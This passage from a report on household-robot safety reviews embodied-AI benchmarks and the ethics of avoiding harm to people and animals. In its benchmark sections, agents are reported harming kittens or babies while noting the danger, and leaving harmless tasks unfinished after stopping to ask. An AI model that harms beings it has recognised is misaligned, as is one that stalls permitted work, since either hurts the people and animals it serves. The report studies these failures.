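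That result is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's 39% in LBJ-Bench and with Grover's trials, where it never refused. The poisoning scenes explain part of the difference from LBJ-Bench. Another possible reason is that Alt gave the models a command for speaking to the person in charge, so they could object or ask a question. When the OpenAI models controlled a robot step by step, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, often because they had stopped to ask. Nobody has yet tested the same model on the same tasks with and without such a command, so this explanation is a guess.

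### Why robot-specific models cause little harm

The VLAs in LBJ-Bench caused less harm than most of the capable VLM agents, but they weren't safer, because the five released models failed in at least 79% of the hazardous episodes. They had been trained on short, simple tasks, and their training data lacked most of the objects in the scenes. The team counted a VLA staying still as a refusal. Only one released model, OpenVLA, did this, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes, and it completed none of the safe scenes either.

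Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) three of the models on 540 demonstrations of similar tasks. The demonstrations included babies and pets, but only with harmless objects such as toy cars and fruit. All three models became more capable and more harmful. The figures are percentages of episodes before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Safe scenes completed | Harm in hazardous scenes |
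|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0 → 16.7 | 1.1 → 11.0 |
| π₀ | 0.0 → 33.3 | 2.0 → 13.8 |
| π₀.₅ | 19.4 → 38.9 | 19.0 → 34.6 |

This would be expected from imitation training, because its objective doesn't penalize harm. The model learns to put an object beside a kitten, and does so whether the object is a toy or a bottle of medicine.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs scenes that require the same movement but differ in whether it is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. Four vision-language-action models (VLAs) trained only on the safe versions got better at the dangerous ones too. On a real arm, π₀ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. Completion rates can make a model look safer than it is. In simulation, π₀ completed the dangerous action in 33% of episodes but reached the point just before it in 61%, and it often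 failed only because of a poor grasp or a slight misalignment.

The same team partly fixed this by adding demonstrations in which the robot is given a dangerous instruction, approaches the objects and then returns to its starting position. On the real arm, this cut completed dangerous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4% without reducing success on the safe ones. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that looked or sounded alike, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object. The dangerous instructions in *HazardArena* also name the danger, so a VLA that has learned to decline "put the cat in the washing machine" may still obey "load the washing machine" when the cat is in the laundry.

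### Four types of failure

To find out why VLM agents caused harm, Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 harmful episodes into four types, based on the short thought the agent wrote with each set of actions. They adapted three of the types from RoboHarm.

| Type | What the agent's thoughts contain | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention failure | No mention of the victim, or of the hazard as a hazard | 48.7% |
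| Reasoning failure | A correct mention of the victim or hazard, but no sign of danger ("set it just left of the baby") | 26.2% |
| Alignment failure | A sign that the agent sees a danger, but it goes ahead | 16.3% |
| Perception failure | A mistake about the victim or hazard, such as saying that a lit stove is off | 8.7% |

Under these rules, planning to avoid something counts as seeing a danger, so the microwave accident would be an alignment failure. This category also includes agents that took the wrong precaution, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that the agent didn't care about the cat. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby". It caused relatively few harmful episodes, but 67.6% of them were of this type.

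The types of failure also varied with what was at risk. Attention failures made up 70.0% of harmful episodes when no living being was at risk, but only 16.9% when a kitten was. Reasoning and alignment failures together made up 79.4% of the harmful episodes with a kitten at risk. The agents usually mentioned the kitten but harmed it anyway. However, some instructions name the kitten, so an agent could mention it without having recognised it in the image.

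### Is perception a minor cause?

The 8.7% figure may understate how much harm better perception would prevent. If an agent shuts a door on a cat without mentioning it, the episode is labeled an attention failure, whether the agent disregarded the cat or never detected it. A language model assigned the labels from a written description of the scene and the agent's thoughts, which the agent writes only after choosing its actions. Three people agreed with the model on 98 of 100 episodes, but they read the same thoughts. Their agreement shows that the rules are clear, though it can't show what the agent had perceived.

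The order of the labeling rules also lowers the figure. "Alignment failure" takes priority over "perception failure", so if an agent notices one danger but misidentifies something else, its mistake isn't counted as a perception failure.

If every attention failure were a missed hazard, perception would account for 57.4% of the harm. The agents' answers about whether instructions were risky help narrow this range. GPT-6 Luna attempted 273 hazardous instructions and called all but about 12 of them risky when asked. Even if all 12 ended in attention failures, at least about 91 of its roughly 103 attention failures involved instructions it had called risky. Repeating this calculation for each of the twelve agents shows that at least 340 of the 596 attention failures involved instructions the agent had called risky. If calling an instruction risky means that the agent had detected the hazard and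 could do so again while acting, perception would account for at most about 30% of the harm.

That assumption is generous, because the answer was only yes or no, so a model could be right for the wrong reason, and the question prompted the model to look for danger. Chen and colleagues also found that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged every scene as dangerous, safe or not, when they used it as a safety judge and gave it only images.

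A model can fail to mention something visible to it because its task has narrowed what it reports. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, added a disc or a yellow star to chest images and asked four models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but it reported the star in nearly all the same images when asked to describe everything. The models are old and the study used only 12 base images, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in a robot.

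A stronger test is to tell an agent what its perception might have missed and see whether it behaves better. In RoboHarm, Sun and colleagues found that misidentifying an object was the most common pattern in the records of the real robot. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as a doll. Yet telling the agents in simulation what every object was did not make them refuse more often. They refused only 18% of the time with the list of objects, compared with 19% without it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request to stab the doll, but when it controlled a robot and had the same list, it called the doll "the non-bread target" and tried to stab it in every trial.

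Better information helped more in other tests. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked models to identify kitchen hazards, such as a phone in a sink, and in a separate task to deal with them while doing a chore. From images alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 52.5% of the hazards and dealt with 33.1%. With an accurate written description of the scene added, it identified 92.5% and dealt with 60.1%. Poor perception had caused the model to miss many hazards, but even with the description it failed to deal with a large share of those it could identify.

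IS-Bench, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), supports the same conclusion. It has 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks, and checks whether an agent takes each precaution at the right time. Unlike in LBJ-Bench, the agent can finish the task safely, for example by wiping a dirty plate before putting an apple on it. With a general reminder to consider safety, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% safely. It took 16.7% of the precautions that had to come before a risky step. When Lu and colleagues told it exactly which conditions to meet, that figure rose to 94.1%. Drawing boxes around the objects in the images raised the share of hazards that models could name by 13.5 percentage points on average, which is direct evidence that perception was a limit. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

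Making a model describe the scene for itself helps much less. Captions written by the models were ineffective in IS-Bench and sometimes made things worse. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) reports negligible safety gains from making an agent describe objects and their positions before planning. A model can't describe what it has missed, so these results don't show that perception is unimportant.

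How much perception matters also depends on how noticeable the danger is. According to *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), models often omitted the relevant object in minor-risk scenes (a rate of 48.0% for GPT-5.1), while reasoning errors became more common in the most severe scenes. In LBJ-Bench, every hazard is visible from the main camera at the start, so perception errors would probably cause a much larger share of the harm if, for example, the kitten were hidden under a towel.

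These tests suggest that perception errors cause well over 8.7% of the harm, and that much of the harm would remain if those errors were fixed. SayDo supports the second point. When its models controlled a robot step by step, they had pointed out the hazard before acting in 55% of the unsafe episodes and did not mention it in another 32%.

### What a reminder changes

The agents in LBJ-Bench were told that they were in a real home and that everything in the images was real. Without this instruction, they often called the baby a doll and continued with the task. Chang and colleagues also tried a stronger version, which added that people, babies and animals were living beings and not dolls, toys or models. With this version, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6% and harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%.

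A one-sentence reminder can't improve a model's vision, so some of the harm must have come from how the agents used what they had already detected. The reminder may have convinced some agents that the kitten was real, or it may simply have prompted them to look for living things. The team notes the second possibility and therefore used the milder sentence for its main results. Even with the reminder, harm occurred in nearly a third of episodes. Asking the agents to write out their reasoning before acting, without any reminder, did not reduce harm. The harm rate was 41.0% with the reasoning and 39.5% without.

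### What the simulated scenes leave out

LBJ-Bench's harm rates measure how often objects reach a dangerous arrangement, not how often anyone gets hurt. The simulator doesn't model heat, fire or breakage. A poisoning scene counts as harmful when the bottle comes to rest within 10 centimetres of the food or the victim, and a collision counts when two bodies touch, however lightly. The rates also don't predict how often robots would create such dangers in a home, because the team chose scenes in which obeying the instruction always leads to the harm condition.

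The scenes are also simpler than a laundry room. Objects are rigid, so the simulator can't represent a heap of clothes, and the animals don't wake up or walk into the scene. Each scene starts from one fixed arrangement, and each VLM agent had one attempt per instruction, so the decimal places in the results for single models overstate their precision.

The test counts only declining as correct. A household robot could often do something better, such as leaving the cat where it is and washing the other clothes. Alt added a safe way to do each of ten SayDo tasks, for example a clear strip of worktop for a knife. Models took the safe option in 55% of episodes when they gave a single answer, but in 29% when they controlled the robot step by step.

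## The duty not to harm people and animals

The designers of a real household robot have to decide what counts as harm, as Chang and colleagues did for their simulated scenes. They must also decide how much of the harm in a home the robot should try to prevent, and how much risk of causing harm it may take to do a chore such as laundry. The medical principle "do no harm" is harder to apply to a robot than it sounds.

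### What the duty forbids

Nonmaleficence is the principle that an agent should avoid causing harm. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, lists it as one of four principles, with beneficence, respect for autonomy and justice. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) adapt it for machines. In their version, an agent should avoid directly causing harm to humans and "other relevant creatures", within some specified scope of responsibility. They write mainly about healthcare, where staff already have this duty and shouldn't escape it by handing a task to a machine, but they expect similar problems wherever robots become more independent.

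The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes beneficence as an obligation to act for the benefit of others, often by preventing or removing possible harms. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to cause harm. A robot fulfils that duty when it avoids leaving socks on the stairs, where someone could fall, and it acts beneficently when it picks up a sock somebody else dropped there. The two duties can conflict. In an example from Hutler and colleagues, beneficence is a reason to perform a risky operation because it might save a patient's limb, but nonmaleficence is a reason not to because it might leave the patient worse off.

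Hutler and colleagues treat nonmaleficence as a minimum standard for medical staff, and note that clinicians often give it special status above the other principles. Beauchamp, in *beneficência*, explains that he and Childress reject any fixed ranking, because the harm an agent causes may be trivial and the harm it could prevent significant. Their view seems right for a robot in a home. If the robot can keep a toddler off a hot stove only by gripping an arm hard enough to bruise it, a robot that always put not causing harm first would let the child burn.

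Nonmaleficence also differs from maximising overall welfare. Hutler and colleagues point out that nonmaleficence doesn't allow killing one person to save five, even though more people would survive. Which principle a robot follows can depend on how its designers score its behaviour. If they add a point for every clean load of laundry and subtract some number of points for every injury, enough clean loads will offset the penalty for injuring a cat.

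The best-known rule for robots is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Hutler and colleagues observe that the second half blurs nonmaleficence and beneficence. It is also very demanding, since a robot that obeyed it literally would have to stop its housework whenever it could protect someone from any harm. The law mentions only human beings, so it doesn't protect animals.

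Robohub's *Ethical robots* describes a design that approximates part of Asimov's laws of robotics. The robot generates its next possible actions, tests each one in an internal model of the world, and blocks those with unsafe consequences. A proposed extension would look for the action that minimises harm to a nearby human. The blocking step corresponds roughly to the duty not to harm, and the extension adds a duty to rescue. Designers could therefore build the blocking step without the extension, but they would need to know which harms count as caused by the robot.

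### Harm through action and inaction

Philosophers disagree about whether doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, believe it is not, and almost all their opponents believe it is. Philosophers also disagree about where to draw the line between the two. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, surveys several attempts. Warren Quinn's account depends on whether the harm comes from an agent's action or inaction, while Philippa Foot's depends, roughly, on whether the agent started or sustained the sequence of events that led to the harm.

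On either account, a robot does harm if it shuts a cat in a washing machine and starts the wash, and allows harm if it rolls past a machine in which a child has shut the cat. Removing a barrier is harder to classify. Suppose a robot opens a stair gate to carry a laundry basket through and leaves the gate open, and a toddler falls, though the robot never touched the child. Woollard discusses Jeff McMahan's account of such cases, according to which it matters, roughly, who supplied the barrier and whether it needed continuing effort to maintain. The parents installed the gate and it would have kept working by itself, so opening it looks like doing harm. If a robot had been holding a heavy shelf off someone and its battery ran out, the harm would look more like something the robot allowed.

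Hutler and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, in which a robot cleaning supermarket aisles knocks away an elderly person's cane or walker and the person falls. A rule against striking people would not prevent this accident, because the robot hits only the cane or walker that was keeping the person upright.

Hutler and colleagues also argue that an agent that has taken on a task can cause harm by failing to act. If a surgical robot fails to remove a sponge from an incision and the patient gets an infection, the robot has caused the infection, not merely allowed it. The same reasoning applies to a laundry robot that discovers the cat after closing the door. If the robot halts, the cat stays trapped in the sealed drum where the robot put it, so the robot has to open the door to avoid causing harm.

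A weakness of this argument is that it makes the robot's duties depend on how someone describes the task. The robot is responsible for the wet floor it leaves if the job is "mop the kitchen safely", but perhaps not if the job is "spread cleaning fluid". A maker could shrink its robot's duties by wording the task narrowly. One reasonable check is to ask what a person who agreed to do the chore would be expected to look after.

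### The robot's sphere of responsibility

Hutler and colleagues use the term "sphere of responsibility" for the harms that a robot must avoid or prevent. Which harms these are depends on the robot's task, abilities and surroundings. An eldercare robot that can't climb stairs can't be responsible for preventing falls upstairs, but it might be responsible for phoning the emergency services if it can detect that someone there has fallen.

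They call this "robot responsibility" to distinguish it from human responsibility. When a person is responsible for an injury, others may feel angry and expect an apology or an attempt to put things right. Saying that a robot is responsible for keeping animals out of the drum means only that its designers should make it keep them out.

Hutler and colleagues also warn against copying human duties into a robot unchanged. A care worker may sometimes be right to challenge a patient's decision if the patient isn't deciding freely, but a robot that learned this from examples might start to judge for itself which patients to overrule. They compare training a robot to training a search-and-rescue dog. A handler can teach the dog a simple substitute for a moral judgement, such as going to children first, without expecting it to weigh one life against another.

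In 2023 they doubted that robots had a better sense of what matters morally than dogs do. GPT-6 Astra's answer about the microwave door showed that a model can now recognize what matters morally better than a dog can. But the model still hit the cat, so the case for training robots in specific, dependable habits remains strong.

### Danger as a relation

A robot can't avoid harms that its designers never thought of. Hutler and colleagues therefore propose a "harm ontology", a systematic list of the harms people are vulnerable to and the features of a scene that could cause them. It would have to distinguish harms from mere physical effects. They argue that if a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into someone's toe, the inconvenience is too slight to be a harm. The supermarket robot may push no harder, but the person with the walker could break a hip.

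Something is dangerous to a particular being only if it has a property that can do damage and the being is both vulnerable and exposed to that property. The same property can be harmless to one being and deadly to another, so force alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

| Property | Little or no danger to | Dangerous to |
|---|---|---|
| A nudge from a cleaning robot | An adult standing firmly | Someone leaning on a walker |
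| The theobromine in chocolate | A person eating a piece | A cat eating a piece |
| The suction of a robot vacuum cleaner | A cat | A ladybird |
| A closed drum filling with water | A sweater | A cat |

One member of the team is building a catalogue of this kind as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Computer vision identifies the objects in a scene and their attributes, and the graph connects these to potential hazards. The system also identifies the people present and their particular vulnerabilities and connects those to the same hazards, so it can infer who is in danger from what.

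A perception error would cause such a system to fail, no matter how complete its catalogue is. If the robot has labelled the cat as a sweater, its description of the scene contains nothing that can drown, so the graph infers that there is no danger.

The proposed catalogue also covers financial, emotional, reputational and cultural harms. Hutler and colleagues mention evidence that elderly people can become as attached to AIBO, a robotic dog, as to a real animal, so a robot could hurt someone just by how it behaves. But their graph describes people's vulnerabilities. To protect a cat, designers would need to add facts about cats, such as which foods poison them and that they climb into warm, enclosed places to sleep.

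### Which harms matter, and who decides

Even a complete list of harms would not settle what the robot should do, because some harms are part of a permissible task. Hutler and colleagues want a surgical robot to accept the incision that surgery requires but avoid nicking an artery. They describe the incision first as an acceptable harm and then as no harm at all. The first description is better, because if the incision were no harm, the robot would have no reason to keep it small. The same reasoning applies in the home. A robot that holds a struggling cat while the owner gives it medicine causes distress for a good reason, but it should still cause as little as possible.

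How much a harm matters can also depend on who is taking the risk. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but may have no duty to stop a competent adult from doing something risky, because adults are entitled to make their own decisions. When the robot cannot determine which case applies, it may need to hand the decision to a person.

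Somebody has to decide in advance how to make these trade-offs. For example, a camera that checks the laundry for animals also films the people in the room. Hutler and colleagues regard some of these questions, such as how to balance facial recognition against privacy, as political and want society to settle them through democratic institutions.

*LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) presents a design for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares certain insects. Bendel argues that in many household situations only the morality of the residents and owners counts, and that the robot should do what its owner would do. Buyers could choose between robots with different moral settings, much as they choose fair-trade coffee.

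This argument works best when the buyer is the only one who bears the consequences. A visiting child, the neighbour's cat and a spider on the floor did not choose the settings of the robot that might hurt them. Letting the owner decide what happens to the spider already assumes that spiders matter little.

### An absolute duty and a fallible robot

So far the robot has known what its actions would do. Once it can be wrong, a strict version of the duty leads to an absurd result:

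1. A robot must never cause harm, however great the benefit.
2. If a robot must never do something, it must also never do anything that has a chance of turning out to be that thing.
3. Every useful action in a home has some chance of causing harm.
4. So a robot must never do anything useful.

The third premise is hard to deny. However carefully a robot has checked the laundry, there is a tiny chance that it has missed a kitten. Huemer (2010) shows in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that the same problem affects any theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over others. For example, if it is always wrong to break a promise, and any action might break a forgotten promise, then every action is wrong.

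The ban would almost never apply if we avoided this problem by rejecting the second premise and applying the ban only when harm is certain, because almost nothing is certain. A robot that was 99% sure there was a cat in the washing machine would be allowed to start the wash if the benefit were large enough.

Another option is to forbid only intentional harm, as some versions of the doctrine of double effect do. Huemer replies that the problem returns when an agent intends to harm someone but is unsure whether that person is innocent. A simpler objection for household robots is that a ban on intentional harm would not cover a robot that washes a cat by mistake, because the robot isn't trying to hurt it.

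The remaining option is a threshold probability of harm, below which a sufficient benefit can justify an action and above which nothing can. Jackson and Smith (2006) object to this view in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. They consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save them, but nobody knows whether the skier is causing the avalanche on purpose. Suppose that killing the skier is absolutely wrong if the threat is unintentional, and that the chance of this is just below the threshold. Then shooting is permissible. But if two such skiers threaten two different groups, the chance that at least one of the shootings is wrong can exceed the threshold, in which case the theory permits each shooting by itself but forbids doing both.

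A laundry robot would reach this point quickly. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000. In the invented example used earlier for a detector's errors, about 1 in 9,450 loads that the robot declares free of cats contains one. If every missed cat is injured, the risk from each load is well below the threshold, but the risk over ten loads is about 1 in 945, which exceeds it. A household that runs five loads a week would therefore break the rule within two weeks, even though each load is permissible on its own.

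A defender of the threshold could apply it to the total risk from all the loads and forbid the tenth. Huemer considers this reply and finds that it leads to strange results. If courts had to keep the total risk of convicting an innocent person below a threshold, the required standard of proof would depend on how many trials had already taken place. Similarly, an old robot would have to stop washing when a new one would be allowed to wash the same load, even though the risk to the cat from that load would be the same.

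Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* by applying it to each person separately. If the duty depends on what each person is entitled to object to, then risks to different people don't need to be added together. For example, if two skiers each face a risk below the threshold, neither is entitled to object to the risk to the other.

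Huemer grants that this helps, but notes that it fails when several actions endanger the same individual. He considers such cases rarer. They are normal in a home, because a household robot works around the same few people and animals every day, so all ten loads of washing endanger the same cat.

Applying the threshold to individuals also has odd results when the victims are chosen at random. In a case adapted from one of Huemer's examples, a maker must choose between two faulty software updates, both with large benefits. One gives a single known cat a risk of death slightly above 1 in 1,000. The other is certain to kill five cats, picked at random from 100,000 homes. Each of those cats faces a risk of only 1 in 20,000, so the rule permits the second update and forbids the first.

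Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If certain harm counts against an action with weight W, then a probability p of that harm counts against it with weight p × W. Suppose a clean load of washing counts in favour of starting the machine with weight 1, and killing the cat counts against it with weight 50,000. If the robot doesn't check the heap and the chance of a cat is 1 in 200, the weight against starting is 250. One check lowers the chance to 1 in 9,450 and the weight to about 5, so the robot should look again. If a further check lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000, the weight falls to 0.5 and the robot may start. Ten such loads carry ten times the risk but also ten times the benefit, so a series of permissible loads is always permissible too.

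The drawback is that a large enough benefit can now justify any harm. Huemer thinks this is acceptable because the weights can be set high enough that it happens only in extreme circumstances. A designer can also keep much of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If causing a death counts ten times as much as failing to prevent one, the robot is still not permitted to kill one person to save five, though it could do so to save eleven. Justifying the weights is harder, because nobody has a principled way to show that a cat's life is worth 50,000 loads of washing rather than 5,000 or five million.

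*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022), one of the newer attempts to preserve a stricter duty, describes a procedure that first rules out any action whose expected "duty value" is too low, then chooses the best of the rest. This resembles the robot design that blocks unsafe actions before choosing among the safe ones, but someone still has to set the threshold.

Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) distinguishes risk based on probability from risk based on what is normal. Roughly, a harm is a serious risk in the second sense if it could happen without anything abnormal occurring. Cats normally sleep in warm heaps of clothes, so a robot that never checks the heap takes a serious risk, however rarely a cat is there. Risks of this kind need not add up the way probabilities do. If an accident on Monday would require something abnormal,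 and so would an accident on Tuesday, then an accident on either day would too. The idea is attractive for a single household but less so for a manufacturer, because a company that expects its detectors to miss 2,600 cats a year can hardly call each miss abnormal.

### Harm to the animal and loss to its owner

When a robot kills a cat, the harm goes beyond the owner's loss of a companion and perhaps some money. If it didn't, there would be no reason for a robot to spare a stray that had wandered into the laundry, and the robot might have to protect an expensive sofa before a cat that cost nothing. Most people would reject both conclusions, whatever the law says about animals as property.

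*Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (Coghlan and Parker, 2023) describes another view on which animals matter only indirectly. Immanuel Kant argued that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people more likely to be cruel to one another. This view explains accidents with robots especially poorly, because a robot that hurts a cat by mistake while nobody is home is unlikely to make anyone crueller. Coghlan and Parker note that most philosophers and scientists now accept that animals matter in themselves. One common reason is that sentient animals, which can experience things such as pain and pleasure, have interests of their own.

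Singer and Tse (2022), in *AI ethics*, go further and defend equal consideration of similar interests. If a cut hurts an animal as much as it would hurt a human, the two pains should count equally. Lives can still differ in value, because some beings may have a stronger interest in continuing to live. A robot that had to choose between killing a child and killing a cat could save the child without treating the cat's pain as unimportant.

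The principle of equal consideration doesn't settle whether a robot may harm one animal to help several. A designer who maximised welfare could accept the principle and allow such harm, but one who gave cats the full protection of nonmaleficence could not allow it. Hutler and colleagues leave the question open. Their definition of nonmaleficence mentions other relevant creatures, but they refer only to human beings when they explain that a robot may not harm anyone to protect others.

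Singer and Tse found that AI ethics had paid little attention to animals. Of 68 published statements on the subject, only two could be said to include them. This neglect matters in practice because animals can't report what a robot did to them or switch it off. Singer and Tse imagine a domestic robot that painfully bumps into a baby while the parents are out of the room and leaves no mark. The lack of a complaint wouldn't make this acceptable, and they argue that the same applies if the robot hits a dog.

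### A cat, a hedgehog and a ladybird

On all these views, the robot must not put the family's own cat in the wash, but they differ on what it may do to keep the cat safe. Suppose the robot shuts the cat in a bedroom whenever it does chores. The owner loses nothing, but whether the cat does depends on what wellbeing is. Coghlan and Parker outline three theories. If only pleasure and pain matter, a cat that sleeps through its confinement loses little. If unsatisfied desires matter, a cat that scratches at the door is worse off. If play, social contact and control over its surroundings are good in themselves, long confinement every day harms even a placid cat. On all three theories, an hour in the bedroom is clearly better for the cat than being put in the washing machine, but a robot that worked all day would need a gentler precaution.

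If harming an animal were wrong only because it harmed the owner, there would be no reason for a robotic mower to avoid a wild hedgehog unless the household happened to like hedgehogs. According to Robophilosophy's *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, commercial mowers repeatedly kill young hedgehogs in the dark. In a project that Bendel initiated, four students built HAPPY HEDGEHOG, a prototype mower that stops when it detects a hedgehog. Its thermal camera finds warm objects, and image recognition trained on hundreds of photographs then checks whether they are hedgehogs.

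The prototype shows that the precaution is feasible, which strengthens the duty to take it. Singer and Tse argue the same about self-driving cars: human drivers sometimes can't react in time to avoid an animal, but if a car's software can do so without much burden on people, its makers have no excuse for leaving that ability out. The same applies to a mower, which could also stay in its dock at night. HAPPY HEDGEHOG's method protects only some animals, though. A toad is about as warm as the surrounding grass, so it would probably not trigger the thermal camera.

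Equal consideration also applies to wild animals that many owners would want dead, such as a mouse in the laundry, which may suffer as much as a hedgehog. A robot that learned its ethics from people would probably learn that preference too. Singer and Tse tested Ask Delphi, a research model trained on 1.7 million examples of human moral judgements. It classed killing a dog, a cat or a fish as wrong, but killing a chicken, a pig or a cow as okay. Newer models may answer differently, but the test shows how a model can learn its ranking of animals from the people who supply the judgements.

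Coghlan and Parker report continuing debate about whether insects are sentient, so it isn't clear that a robot harms anyone when it kills one. The design of Bendel's LADYBIRD doesn't depend on settling this. It uses a decision tree with a written reason at each branch. The robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. The design focuses on small creatures because a cat is too large for the robot to suck up. The robot uses colour, the pattern of spots and image recognition to tell a ladybird from something like a piece of pizza. If it finds a ladybird, it stops and may alert the user. Bendel also considered having the robot collect ladybirds in a separate container for release, but noted that this could injure them.

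Bendel would spare ladybirds largely because people like them and benefit when they eat aphids. He would also let owners have a robot vacuum cleaner that sucks up spiders if they want one, though he admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. If spiders can suffer, being unpopular does not make them suffer less.

An absolute duty not to harm would be unworkable, because there is always some chance that an insect is on the floor and that it can feel pain. Huemer's weighting accounts for both uncertainties. If p is the chance that the robot crushes an insect and q is the chance that the insect can suffer, the reason against cleaning has a weight of p × q × W, where W is the weight it would have if both were certain. For one beetle this may be tiny. But Singer and Tse warn that the number of animals matters, and argue that a self-driving car should refuse to cross a road covered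 with migrating crabs, even though crabs are less certain to be sentient than vertebrates.

They also acknowledge that a car needs more computing power to recognise and consider each additional kind of animal, and that few people would buy a car that could not be driven wherever there were insects. If the car that protects the most animals fails commercially, cars that protect fewer will take the market. Singer and Tse therefore suggest that car makers start with the animals that are easiest to identify. A household robot that followed this advice would put cats and dogs first, and would probably still run over some insects.

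## What a robot should do when it is unsure

An absolute duty not to harm would stop a household robot from doing anything, so its designers have to accept some risk and decide how hard the robot should work to reduce it. A robot that is unsure about a heap of laundry can look again, ask someone, refuse the job or go ahead. Designers can also limit where the robot works, rely on pet tags, or add software that blocks dangerous movements.

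### When another look is worth the time

A simple rule is that the robot should look again when

p × W > c

where p is the chance of harm if it goes ahead, W is how bad the harm would be, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes one minute and washing a cat is 100,000 times as bad as losing that minute. In the earlier invented example, a load that the detector has cleared once still has a 1 in 9,450 chance of containing a cat. The expected harm is 100,000 / 9,450, or about 10.6 minutes, so the robot should spend another minute looking.

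Suppose the second look has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first look's. Out of a million loads, the two looks would clear 2 that contain a cat and about 898,000 that don't, so the chance that a cleared load contains a cat is about 1 in 449,000. The expected harm is now 0.22 minutes, which is less than the time a third look would take, so the robot should start the wash.

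The figure of 100,000 is arbitrary, but the number of looks doesn't depend on it much. A second look is worthwhile if washing a cat is worse than wasting about a week of the robot's time, a third if it is worse than wasting about ten months, and a fourth if it is worse than about 40 years. Two owners could disagree about the cat's value by a factor of 40, and the time their robots spend checking would still differ by only about a minute per load.

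A second look helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. If a towel hid the cat the first time and nothing has moved, it will hide the cat again. Suppose the first look misses 100 cats in a million loads of laundry, and half of those cats are covered. A second look from the same place would find 49 of the 50 uncovered cats and none of the covered ones, leaving 51. If 100,000 households ran five loads a week, their robots would miss about 1,300 cats a year, compared with 52 if the two looks were independent.

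Covered cats also expose a flaw in the simple rule. The expected harm after the second look is still 5.7 minutes, so a robot that followed the rule would look again and again from the same place and find almost nothing. A better rule compares the cost of a check with the harm it can be expected to prevent:

(p − p′) × W > c

Here p′ is the chance that the robot would still cause the harm after the check. For an independent look, p′ is only 2% of p, and the two rules give nearly the same result. If a towel would certainly hide any cat that was there, p′ equals p and another picture would not help, so the robot should lift the towel instead. The value of c should include any time lost to false alarms.

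### Other viewpoints and other sensors

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, point out that a stationary robot facing an unchanging scene learns nothing new after a handful of images. They built a robot that takes this into account. It searched buildings for doors and signs, and learned how closely its detections from neighbouring positions agreed. It then chose the route with the lowest combined penalty for travel and expected mistakes about what it had found. It detected objects significantly better than robots using other methods, in simulation and in real buildings. In the laundry room, going around the heap would help if a sleeve hid the cat from one side, but not if the cat were underneath the clothes.

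An unsure robot can learn things from a different sensor that another picture wouldn't show. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, made a simulated arm drop objects because its grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or the surface was too slippery. They then trained software to identify the cause. It was right 99% of the time from force readings but never more than 55% of the time from images. The simulator doesn't draw weight or friction, so the experiment favoured the force sensors, and a real camera might show an arm sagging under a heavy load. Still, if a robot began to lift a ten-pound cat that it had taken for a sweater, a force sensor in its wrist would clearly show that the load was too heavy to be a sweater. The robot would get this reading only once it had begun to lift the cat, so it would have to lift every bundle slowly enough to put it down again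 safely.

### Asking a person

Pathak and Krishna also calculated when a robot should ask for help. Their example assigns a penalty of 1 unit to a repair, 10 more if the repair is wrong, and 3 to a question. The person gives a correct answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected penalty is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The two penalties are equal when the diagnosis is right about 59% of the time.

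Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models, and none adjusted how often it asked as the calculation required when the stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10. The models' stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, chose "cannot be determined" for every dropped object when that option was last in the list, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it was first, so its apparent caution was mostly a response to the layout of the question. These were small models with downloadable weights, and larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and explicit costs, and ignore the model's own confidence.

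A question also helps only if the robot understands the answer. When four models asked a scripted person for the cause, they reached 70% to 81% accuracy if the person named it in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the person used everyday language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", two of the four fell to about 50%. People can also answer without checking. If an owner calls from the next room that the cat is usually upstairs, the robot may take this as permission to start, although the cat may be nearby.

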